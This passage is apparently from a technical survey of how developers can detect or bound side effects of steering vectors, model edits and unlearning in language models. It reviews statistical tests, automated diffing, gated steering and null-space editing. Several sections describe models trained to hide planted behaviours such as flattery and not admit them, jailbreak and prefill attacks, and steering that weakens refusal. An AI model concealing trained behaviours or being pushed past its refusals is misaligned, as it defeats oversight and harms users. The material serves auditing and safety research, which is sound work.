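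Their fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to side effects. They trained a model on 1,000 examples of code but still took the test's prompts from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, without anyone having to predict how training on code would alter encyclopedia prose.

Later work casts doubt on the detection rates. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) repeated the test on compressed versions of smaller models and detected the compression less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate at which a 5% test flags identical models. It also measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. A developer should therefore run both assistants on the same software and include a known change of the relevant size as a positive control. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative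 test by Zhu and colleagues, which takes one answer per prompt from the model under test and typically 100 from the reference model. The test ranks the single answer against the others using the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

A pass is weak support for a claim that nothing changed. Even at 77% power, an altered model passes about one time in four. The distance between two different models can also be zero, because it depends only on matching tokens. A small distance therefore doesn't limit every behaviour as a small total variation does. A failure is better evidence that something changed, but it doesn't identify the change or prove harm. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

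### Searching without a list

A language model can do much of the reading needed to find out what an intervention changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the original and modified models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to score which of the two probably wrote each of a new set of answers, without being told the source. The method keeps the hypothesis if these scores separate the models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents.

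One experiment used a model with ten factual edits made by ROME. The model's answers to standard yes-or-no questions about personality barely changed. In free text, however, it repeatedly brought up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, but a test battery would probably not have checked for unprompted mentions of Albania.

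The results still depend on which prompts the search uses. For a model made to unlearn the Harry Potter books, the search found no differences in 135 groups of personality prompts, but an average of 10 in 50 groups of prompts about people and other entities. In those cases, the model's completions were vaguer and less accurate. Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare or adversarial failures.

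### How much is left to find?

A search of this kind never ends by itself, so the developer needs some estimate of what remains. Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 pairs of answers, sorts the side effects into kinds, and sees 6 of those kinds exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next pair shows a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / pairs read = 6 / 2,000 = 0.3%

This makes sense because 6 of the 2,000 pairs in the sample each show a kind that is absent from the other 1,999, and the next pair is in the same position as each of those 2,000 was.

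The estimate dates from 1953, and ecologists use it to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs to look for crashes. He treated each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which puts the chance that the next input takes a new path at 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. No input had caused a crash, and a first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme notes that this holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Likewise, for the concise assistant, the estimate covers only messages from the stated distribution and side effects that the reviewer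 recognises.

The 0.3% is an estimate and not a bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, under which the error in a sample of N is, with 95% confidence, at most

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln 80 / N)

For 2,000 pairs that is 11 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 260,000 pairs.

Testing in two batches gives a much tighter bound. The developer lists the kinds of side effect found in one batch of pairs, then draws 2,000 fresh pairs and counts those that show a kind not on the list. If there are 6, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on their rate is 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The bound also covers kinds that nobody has seen yet, because they aren't on the list either.

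With that method, the developer has to choose the sample size in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that the developer can check after every session, stopping as soon as it is low enough. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold u. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by

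1 + λ · (u − x)

where x is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true chance is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, so a twentyfold gain is strong evidence that it has dropped below u. The full method averages over many sizes of bet and many starting times, because early sessions produce many new failures and would ruin a gambler who started at once.

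On a set of 4,961 real coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. A 10% bound is a modest assurance for that much testing, because only about a fifth of the sessions were candidates for containing any failure. Using an automatic judge with spot checks reduced the number of sessions that needed reliable labels to 896, but increased the total number of sessions to 8,943.

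All these figures depend on what counts as one kind of side effect. If all missing warnings count as one kind, the reviewer will soon stop finding new kinds, but if missing warnings about heating elements and blades count separately, the reviewer may keep finding new kinds for months. As a practical rule, Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't deal with it. The figures also don't measure severity. A 0.3% chance of a new kind of side effect could be a chance of an odd greeting or of advice that electrocutes someone.

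### Comparing internal features

Searching the answers can reveal only the changes that appear in them, so some researchers compare the models' activations instead, hoping to detect changes even if no test prompt elicits them. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) run about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and modified models and record the activations at one layer. They train a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs both sets of activations from a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, using only a few at a time. They then measure each feature's strength in each model. For each feature that became stronger or weaker, a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description, such as "biblical or religious contexts". The method, called MNEME, doesn't need the data used for the modification.

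Kassem and colleagues first applied the method to three models after unlearning of hazardous knowledge, to predict which subjects in a general exam the models had got worse at. It was right for 92% to 98% of subjects, against 47% for random guessing. They also tested it on a model fine-tuned on insecure code, where its accuracy was again 92%. However, it identified only 63% of the subjects that had got worse, which is the figure that matters for a claim of no side effects. The published figures imply that fewer than a fifth of subjects were affected, so a method that never predicted any damage would have been right about 80% of the time.

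The other results are also mixed. For the harmful behaviour that insecure code brings out, the paper reports 68% accuracy in its results and 50% in its introduction. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, MNEME scored 93%, but GPT-4o scored 94% by guessing from the type of training, without looking inside the model.

Reading the answers may work about as well as comparing internal features. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain language model with a method based on internal features. Both found undocumented differences between two releases of Gemini. A manual check confirmed, for example, that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends comparing features as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns" and using other methods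 to confirm the findings.

### What planted behaviours can measure

Researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know to measure what a search misses. Pope and colleagues gave a model 36 different personas through its prompt, and their search recovered the persona in every run. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. An agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

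The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%, so even the best search failed in 42% of runs. Tools based on the model's internals did less well. A stronger investigator might do better, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

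The success rate also depended heavily on the training method. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the milder training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs. For models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the average over all tools was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points. If the training method can change the detection rate this much for the same 14 behaviours, the rate for planted behaviours is a poor guide to side effects that arise in some other way.

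Natural side effects are probably harder to find than planted ones, for several reasons. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a natural problem may be more diffuse. A benchmark also needs behaviours that someone can describe in a sentence, because otherwise nobody could mark the guesses. Planted behaviours also tend to be strong. In the study by Pope and colleagues, ranking answers using a hypothesis about a planted persona put the altered model's answer above the original's 94% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For the real interventions, the averages were between 58% and 74%.

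In other respects, natural side effects could be easier to find than planted behaviours. A concise assistant hasn't been trained to conceal what the vector did to it, and its developer can compare it with the unmodified assistant, which the investigating agent couldn't do. Kempf and colleagues, for example, examined a model trained to make a hidden assumption about gender. Both of their methods missed the assumption but found real side effects of the training.

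A developer therefore can't correct for missed side effects by dividing the number found by the detection rate, the way one could for the judge that caught 80% of planted omissions. That correction was reasonable because the planted omissions resembled the ones the judge had to count, but a developer can't plant a realistic copy of a side effect that nobody has thought of. A better test, though still a biased one, is to run the search on models with natural side effects that other people have already discovered and see whether it finds them.

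## Can an intervention be built so that it provably changes nothing else?

A developer may miss some side effects no matter how long they search. An alternative is to build the intervention so that it can't change the output for certain inputs. A proof of this covers every behaviour on those inputs, including ones nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover any other input, so the developer still has to measure how much of the real traffic the proof covers.

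### Acting only when a condition holds

Suppose customers complain about long answers only to simple questions, such as when the shop opens. The developer could use a gate, a check that switches the concision vector on for simple questions and off for everything else. When the vector is off, the software performs the same calculations as the unmodified assistant, so every possible answer has the same probability as before. This holds only for one answer at a time, because if the vector was on earlier in the conversation, the assistant is continuing from a different text.

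A gate that has to recognise simple questions from the model's activations will sometimes be wrong, unlike the earlier rule that adds the vector only in support chats.

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, built a gate of this kind for correcting individual errors. For each correction, GRACE stores the activation that the faulty input produced just before a chosen layer, a replacement for that layer's output, and a radius. If a new input has activation h, then

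layer output = stored replacement, if h lies within the radius of the nearest stored activation

layer output = usual output, otherwise

The model's weights never change, so an input outside every radius gets exactly its old output.

Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected three small models and then repeated the models' original tests. After 1,000 corrections, a question-answering model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.69. GPT2-XL predicted ordinary text as well after 1,392 corrections as before. But the accuracy of a model that sorts court documents by topic fell from 99% to 81% after 381 corrections. At least 18% of those documents must have fallen within the radius of some correction. The corrections taught the model newer sorting rules, so some of the lost accuracy may come from applying the new rules to old documents. Whether that is a side effect depends on whether the developer wanted old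 documents to be sorted by the old rules.

In a test with 3,000 corrections, a small radius best preserved the original score, but a larger one corrected more rewordings of the same questions. GRACE enlarges or shrinks existing radii as corrections arrive, so the set of protected inputs changes and the developer has to measure it again.

A gated intervention can preserve a model's other behavior simply because its gate never opens, so a preservation score has to come with evidence that the intervention worked. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to make a model forget facts about fictitious authors with WISE, a method that keeps its edits in a separate memory. The model scored 0.610 for general usefulness, almost the same as the 0.614 of a model that had never learned those facts. However, WISE didn't apply its edits when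 the model generated text, so the model kept reciting the facts.

### When the gate opens wrongly

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, applied gating to steering. Their method, CAST, uses one vector to make the model refuse and another to decide when it should:

h′ = h + f · α · v

Here v is the refusal vector and α is its strength. The gate f is 1 if the activation h aligns closely enough with a condition vector, and 0 otherwise. At some layers the comparison is reversed. To find a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues compared activations on 4,050 harmful prompts with those on ordinary instructions. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups.

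The separation can fail on prompts that belong to neither group. When *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 0% in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Because *AlphaSteer* presents a competing method, its CAST baseline may not have been well tuned. Still, the measured positions of the problems relative to the threshold explain the failure, and a developer who checked the gate only on ordinary instructions would not have anticipated it.

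*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found the opposite error when it used CAST to reduce toxic text. In Gemma-2-2B, the gate often stayed closed, which left the model's abilities intact but did little to reduce toxicity. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CAST lowered scores on a general knowledge test and made the model worse at predicting text.

The usual way of setting the threshold makes the gate more likely to open wrongly than a developer might want. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) and *PatchBench* (2026) both set CAST's threshold by maximising F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of openings that were correct. Suppose a gate catches 95% of harmful prompts and opens wrongly on 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if only 1 in 1,000 real messages is harmful, the same gate will open wrongly more than 50 times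 for each correct opening.

Some methods described as conditional have no condition that turns them off. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), SADI selects certain elements of a model's activations and amplifies them in proportion to their strength on the current input. The size of the change depends on the input, but no input is guaranteed to be unaffected. One form of Angular Steering rotates an activation only if it already points towards the target feature. It checks this throughout the model, so an answer is guaranteed to be unchanged only if no activation passes the check.

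For the concise assistant, the important error is the gate opening on a repair question, because a shorter answer might omit a safety warning. Suppose the developer replays 3,000 of September's messages and finds that the gate opened on six repair questions. The method used earlier for side effects then gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the share of such messages that are repair questions on which the gate opens. The intervention can change answers to repair questions only within that 0.4%. The developer has to identify the repair questions, but doesn't need a judge that can recognise every possible side effect.

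This bound doesn't cover the simple questions on which the gate is supposed to open. If the vector makes the assistant give the wrong opening hours, the gate will not prevent it.

### What "Steering Without Side Effects" measured

If a gate will sometimes open wrongly, the developer can try to reduce the harm this does. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for this, called KL-then-steer.

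The first stage trains the model on ordinary questions while steering it with a randomly chosen vector at a random strength. The training minimises the KL divergence between the steered model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model without steering. In the second stage, a classifier flags suspicious prompts and the software steers the model only on those.

The training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that steering still worked on jailbreaks. They attribute this to jailbreaks being unlike the training questions. If they are right, a harmless message that is also unlike the training questions, such as ten pages of error logs, may get the vector's full effect too.

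The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with steering applied to every prompt. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
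| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At the moderate steering strength, the training reduced the drop in MT-Bench score from 0.48 points to 0.10, which could be noise on 80 questions. But steering at that strength had prevented few attacks. At the higher strength, which prevented more prefill attacks, the trained model's score still dropped by 1.36 points, about a quarter less than the original model's 1.86.

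The paper's abstract claims only that the technique "decreases the side effects of steering", and its discussion of limitations says that a trade-off remains. The title makes a stronger claim than either. The abstract also says the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but in the main results, the largest reduction for a model with KL training is from 20.3% to 13.5%, about a third, and that model also had extra safety training.

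The classifiers also made errors. A simple one that reads the model's activations flagged 20% of the MT-Bench questions by mistake. Llama Guard 2, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, flagged none of them, though with only 80 questions its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. On the test set of harmful requests, which included some ambiguous ones, the two classifiers flagged 67% and 70%.

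Using Llama Guard 2 as a gate on the original model gave results comparable to KL training without a gate. Since it flagged no MT-Bench question, the original model answered them all unsteered, so steering couldn't have affected the score. Combining the gate with KL training removes this guarantee, because a fine-tuned model now produces every answer, even when the gate is closed. Stickland and colleagues found it difficult to maintain the fine-tuned model's performance when it wasn't steered. The unsteered scores in the table are close before and after training, but a few close scores don't prove that training changed nothing else.

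### Editing without disturbing stored inputs

A factual edit changes the weights for every input, so it has no gate that can turn it off for unrelated inputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the weight change to one that has no effect on a stored collection of inputs.

The edited part of the model is a matrix W, which multiplies an input vector k to give an output Wk. Fang and colleagues collect the input vectors for facts they want to preserve and make them the columns of a matrix K₀. If the edit adds Δ to the weights, the preserved outputs become

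(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀

These stay the same if ΔK₀ is zero. To achieve that, Fang and colleagues find the directions u in which no preserved input has any component, so that uᵀK₀ = 0. These directions make up the null space that gives the method its full name. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of this kind, each of length one, then P = UUᵀ is a projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in them. Because UᵀK₀ = 0, it follows that PK₀ = 0. The edit uses ΔP in place of Δ, and

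(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

For example, let W = (2, 1, 0), which maps each three-dimensional input to a single number. Suppose the edit must preserve the outputs for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are 2 and 1. The only direction orthogonal to both inputs is the third axis, so the edit may change only the third weight.

Suppose the developer wants the input (1, 0, 1) to give 5 instead of 2. Changing the weights to (2, 1, 3) achieves this. Both preserved inputs still give 2 and 1, and the output for every linear combination of them is also unchanged. For example, (4, −2, 0) gives 6 before and after. Without the projection, the developer might have spread the change over the first and third weights, giving (3.5, 1, 1.5). That also produces 5 for the edited input, but it changes the output for the first preserved input from 2 to 3.5.

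The input (0, 1, 0.5), which wasn't in the collection, has a component on the third axis, and its output changes from 1 to 2.5. In general, the output for an input k changes by ΔPk, so the larger Pk is, the more an edit can change that output. A developer can compute the size of Pk for real traffic before making any edit.

### From the exact proof to the working method

The proof requires directions in which no preserved input has any component. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, far more than the inputs have dimensions, so few directions meet this requirement exactly. They therefore compute the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how large the preserved inputs' components are in each direction, and treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is 0.01 or less.

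Adding a third preserved input, (0, 0, 0.09), to the example shows the effect of the cut-off. No direction is now completely free, so an exact method could not make the edit. But the eigenvalue for the third axis is 0.09² = 0.0081, which is under the cut-off, so the approximate method treats that axis as free and makes the edit. The output for the new preserved input moves from 0 to 0.27. A larger edit would move it further, whereas an exact edit of any size would leave the preserved outputs unchanged.

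The proof also concerns vectors entering an edited layer, while a developer cares about answers to prompts. The layer receives one vector for each token in the prompt. The answer is certain to stay the same only if all those vectors, and the vectors for the answer's tokens, lie in the protected directions.

In the published results, the edits still disturbed other facts, though less than rival methods did. After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from the CounterFact benchmark, the share of neighbouring facts on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT it fell to 51.6%. The score didn't fall on a second benchmark, where the questions were unrelated to the edits. The drop on neighbouring facts may have occurred because they were missing from the Wikipedia sample, or because the cut-off let some change through. The published scores aren't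 enough to distinguish these explanations, but a developer could do so by measuring ΔPk on both kinds of input.

Fang and colleagues also found no loss on six general language tests after 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B ranked the newly written fact above the other answer 49% of the time, down from 99%, and its score on neighbouring facts was also 49%. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. By 10,000 edits, its score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on a test of refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

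One explanation they suggest is that the edits use up the free directions. The three-dimensional example has only one. If the next edit requires (0, 1, 1) to give 0, the third weight has to be −1, but the previous edit requires it to be 3. AlphaEdit is designed to protect earlier edits as well as the preserved facts, and after enough edits it can't do both.

Suresh and Hariharan's figures warrant some caution because GPT-J also fell to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% by 10,000. Further editing is unlikely to repair a model that has really collapsed, so a fault in the evaluation may explain part of the drop. They leave this question open. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or the released code was responsible.

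The method largely failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, only 45% of the edits worked, and the score on neighbouring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step in Gemma-2 that rescales the layer's output. That could explain the failed edits, but it doesn't explain the harm to neighbouring facts, because rescaling an unchanged output gives an unchanged result.

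### How often will an edit fire on other inputs?

AlphaEdit protects inputs the developer has stored. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how often an edit will affect inputs that nobody has stored, if those inputs come from a stated distribution.

Their edit corrects the model's answer to a single prompt. It adds a detector, one artificial neuron that fires when the activation at the end of a prompt points in nearly the same direction as the activation for the edited prompt. When the detector fires, it triggers the corrected answer. The theorem bounds the chance that a random prompt fires it:

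P(detector fires) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

The quantity n is the intrinsic dimension of the model's activations, which measures how widely they spread out. To define it, let p be the probability that two random prompts have activations too close together for the detector's threshold to separate. Then

n = −1 − log₂ p

Substituting this into the bound gives √p, where the square root comes from comparing pairs of prompts. Suppose a share q of prompts fires the detector. Two random prompts then both fire it with probability q². Any two prompts that fire it are close to the edited prompt, so they must also be fairly close to each other. Only a share p of pairs are that close, so q² is at most p, and q is at most √p.

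For example, if one pair in a million is too close, n is about 19 and the detector fires on at most 1 prompt in 1,000. In a model whose activations all lie close together, p is near 1 and the bound is useless.

Sutton and colleagues estimated n from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. If only one of those pairs were too close, the estimated bound would be 0.007%. If the same prompts were run through a finished edit and none made it fire, the upper bound would be 0.015%, so for one edit the theorem has little advantage over a direct test. The theorem is more useful for many edits, because one estimate of n covers every edit at that layer with that threshold, including edits the developer hasn't designed yet. Both methods depend on the prompts resembling those in use.

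Tests on Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and Mamba used 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, made one at a time. Almost no other prompt in the dataset triggered a detector in the middle or later layers. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension, so the guarantee there was weaker.

The theorem doesn't cover everything such an edit can change. To make room for the detector, the method overwrites an existing neuron that has small weights, and losing that neuron can alter answers even if the detector never fires. In the later layers, this loss accounted for most of the measured disturbance. Sutton and colleagues also describe a version that puts the detectors in a new block and overwrites nothing. A detector in this block outputs exactly zero below its threshold, so it is a gate in the strict sense. They point out that GRACE works in much the same way, and that intrinsic dimension therefore also indicates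 how selective GRACE can be.

The theorem counts one check per prompt, but a neuron in the model processes every token, so an answer of 500 tokens gives it about 500 more chances to fire. The new block can also hold thousands of corrections, each with its own detector. With 4,000 detectors, each would need a bound of 1 in 4 million to guarantee that the chance of any firing on a given prompt is below 0.1%. Sutton and colleagues measured very low firing rates even with many detectors, so this calculation is probably too pessimistic, but a developer who wants to rely on the lower figure has to measure it.

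High selectivity also limits what an edit can do. Each edit is designed to change the answer to one prompt, so a customer who words the question differently may still get the old wrong answer. Loosening the threshold would cover more rewordings, but it would raise p and weaken the bound.

### What is left to test

Each of these proofs replaces the open question of what else an intervention might change with a narrower, measurable one. For the concision vector, the developer can measure how often the gate opens on a repair question. The ordinary tests are still necessary, but the developer can concentrate them on the messages that open the gate.

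Like the limit on total variation, this helps only with inputs that the intervention is not supposed to affect. If the developer wants every answer to be shorter, there are no such inputs.

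## Can knowledge of a model's internals show that nothing else will change?

A developer who wants every answer to be shorter has no inputs to exempt, so a guarantee by design can't help. The developer can instead argue from an explanation of how the model works, though the conclusion will be only as reliable as that explanation. Suppose researchers have identified the direction along which the model represents the length of its answers. If the concision vector changes only that direction, and nothing else in the model depends on it, then no other behaviour should change on any prompt, including untested ones.

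### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the model uses the direction for the target behaviour and nothing else. If the model represents "short" and "unsure" partly along the same direction, pushing it towards one also pushes it towards the other.

A claim of no side effects also requires that no later part of the model uses the direction for another purpose. Each layer adds its results to a shared list of numbers that later layers take as input. A later layer that affects whether the model mentions a risk might therefore respond to the length signal, since a short answer has less room for warnings. This could happen even if the model represents length and risk along entirely different directions.

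Finally, the explanation has to be complete enough. Researchers who trace a behaviour to a few components usually leave part of it unexplained, and a side effect could arise in that part.

The obvious way to check these premises is to push along the direction and see which other behaviours change. This check covers only a chosen list of behaviours and prompts, so it yields another battery claim and can miss changes outside the list. The mechanistic argument adds evidence only if its premises have other support, such as the geometry of the activations, a trace of how information moves through the model, or a proof.

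### Does a direction serve only one behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from the study of steering side effects by Ong and colleagues. They listed 67 behaviours, ranging from asking clarifying questions to adding security checks to code, and derived a direction for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behaviour. They then measured how these directions affected all the other behaviours.

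For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then generated four answers at each of five strengths to each of 96 prompts, or about 128,000 answers per model. A larger language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j was

effect = (average slope of j's score against strength) × (width of i's range of strengths)

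After correction for the number of pairs, the effect was significant in 33% of pairs in the smaller Gemma model and about 50% in the other two, so a typical direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The number varied widely across directions. In the smaller Gemma model, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

These figures leave out effects below the study's detection limit. In the two larger models, the strongest tenth of the significant effects exceeded three-quarters of a point. Random directions had almost no effect, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular direction the developer chooses rather than from disturbing the activations in general. However, this control covered only six combinations of behaviour and prompt set and used one random seed.

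A direction for concision is especially unlikely to affect only concision. A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Directions at the elaborate end increased initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation together, while directions at the terse end reduced them. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted the scores for the length of each answer, so the judge's reaction to length doesn't explain it. Measured by squared size, the pattern also accounted for 60% of the significant effects on four core safety behaviours in the Qwen model, and just over 40% in the Gemma models.

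### Does a small overlap mean a small risk?

Developers can try to avoid side effects by checking how far the steering vector points in the direction of some behaviour they want to protect. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the concision vector were perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, the developer might conclude that it does not affect refusals.

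Ong and colleagues tested this reasoning across all their behaviours. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating similarity to side effects among the rest, and used it to predict the effects involving the omitted behaviour. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation. The best of several refinements reached 23%, but different refinements did best on different models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which to use.

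No version of the check could have done very well, because side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and cosine similarity is the same either way. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. For these pairs, the check gives the same answer in both directions, so it must be wrong about one.

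For refusal, the check did no better than chance. If it worked, vectors that point further towards refusal would increase refusals more, but the correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.06 to 0.19. These results rule out the moderately strong relationship that a safety check would need, but they don't establish that there is no relationship. The researchers report that an equivalence test for that failed.

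*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how this changed the success of jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. When the jailbreak told the model to begin its answer with a given sentence, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in this change between vectors in five models, and for 2% in the smallest.

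Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests preceded by an attack, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests without attacks. Li and colleagues' published statistics also imply that they tested only about nine vectors per model, compared with roughly fifty in the other study. In a sample that small, a few vectors with strong effects can produce a high figure. Similarity to refusal may still predict resistance to some attacks but predict little about everyday refusals.

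The more useful experiment for a claim of no side effects is one in which Li and colleagues removed the overlap. If r is the refusal direction, with length one, they replaced each steering vector v with

v′ = v − (v · r) r

The new vector is exactly perpendicular to r, so it passes any similarity check. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original vectors changed the success rate of the same attack by an average of 20.6 points, and the corrected vectors changed it by 17.4. Averaged over all the attack settings, the correction reduced the change by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect on safety remained after the measured overlap was removed.

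Li and colleagues offer two explanations, which correspond to two of the premises above. The first is that refusal depends on several directions, as other researchers have reported, so removing one leaves the others exposed. This would mean that the explanation of refusal was incomplete. The second is that later layers turn the corrected vector back into a push against refusal, which would mean that something downstream responds to a direction that looked unrelated. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Ong and colleagues also cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in which making personality-trait vectors perpendicular to one another did not stop them from interfering.

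A developer who finds a large overlap with refusal has good reason to test refusals carefully, but finding a small one doesn't justify skipping those tests.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

If later layers transform the push, a better check would trace it through those layers. Ong and colleagues built a forecast that does this, using 1,288 to 2,039 answers from each unsteered model.

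First, they trained a probe for each behaviour. A probe is a set of weights, r, that estimates the judge's score from the activation at a chosen layer. Next, they trained a matrix W to predict the activation at that layer from the activation at the layer where steering happens, four or five layers earlier. To forecast a side effect, they multiplied the steering vector by W to estimate what the push becomes, and compared the result with the probe:

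forecast effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive number predicts more of the behaviour and a negative one predicts less.

The extra step matters even in a toy model whose activations have two numbers. Suppose the concision vector is (1, 0) and the probe for giving examples is (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so a direct comparison predicts no effect. But if the intervening layers turn (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.5), the forecast is 0.8 × 0 + (−0.5) × 1 = −0.5, or fewer examples. The reverse forecast can still be zero. If the layers leave the direction for giving examples, (0, 1), unchanged, adding it has no predicted effect on a concision probe at (1, 0).

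Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had not used to fit it, and only on those that the probes could recognise reliably. They checked whether the behaviour had moved in the predicted direction for the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects. The table compares the results with those from the same test using plain cosine similarity. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

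| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Direction correct, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of the largest real effects that the forecast flagged | 19% | 23% | 18% |

The forecast did slightly better than cosine similarity on all three models, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Its advantage was clearer when ranking all of a vector's side effects from most positive to most negative, where it did significantly better in five of six comparisons. It can also cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

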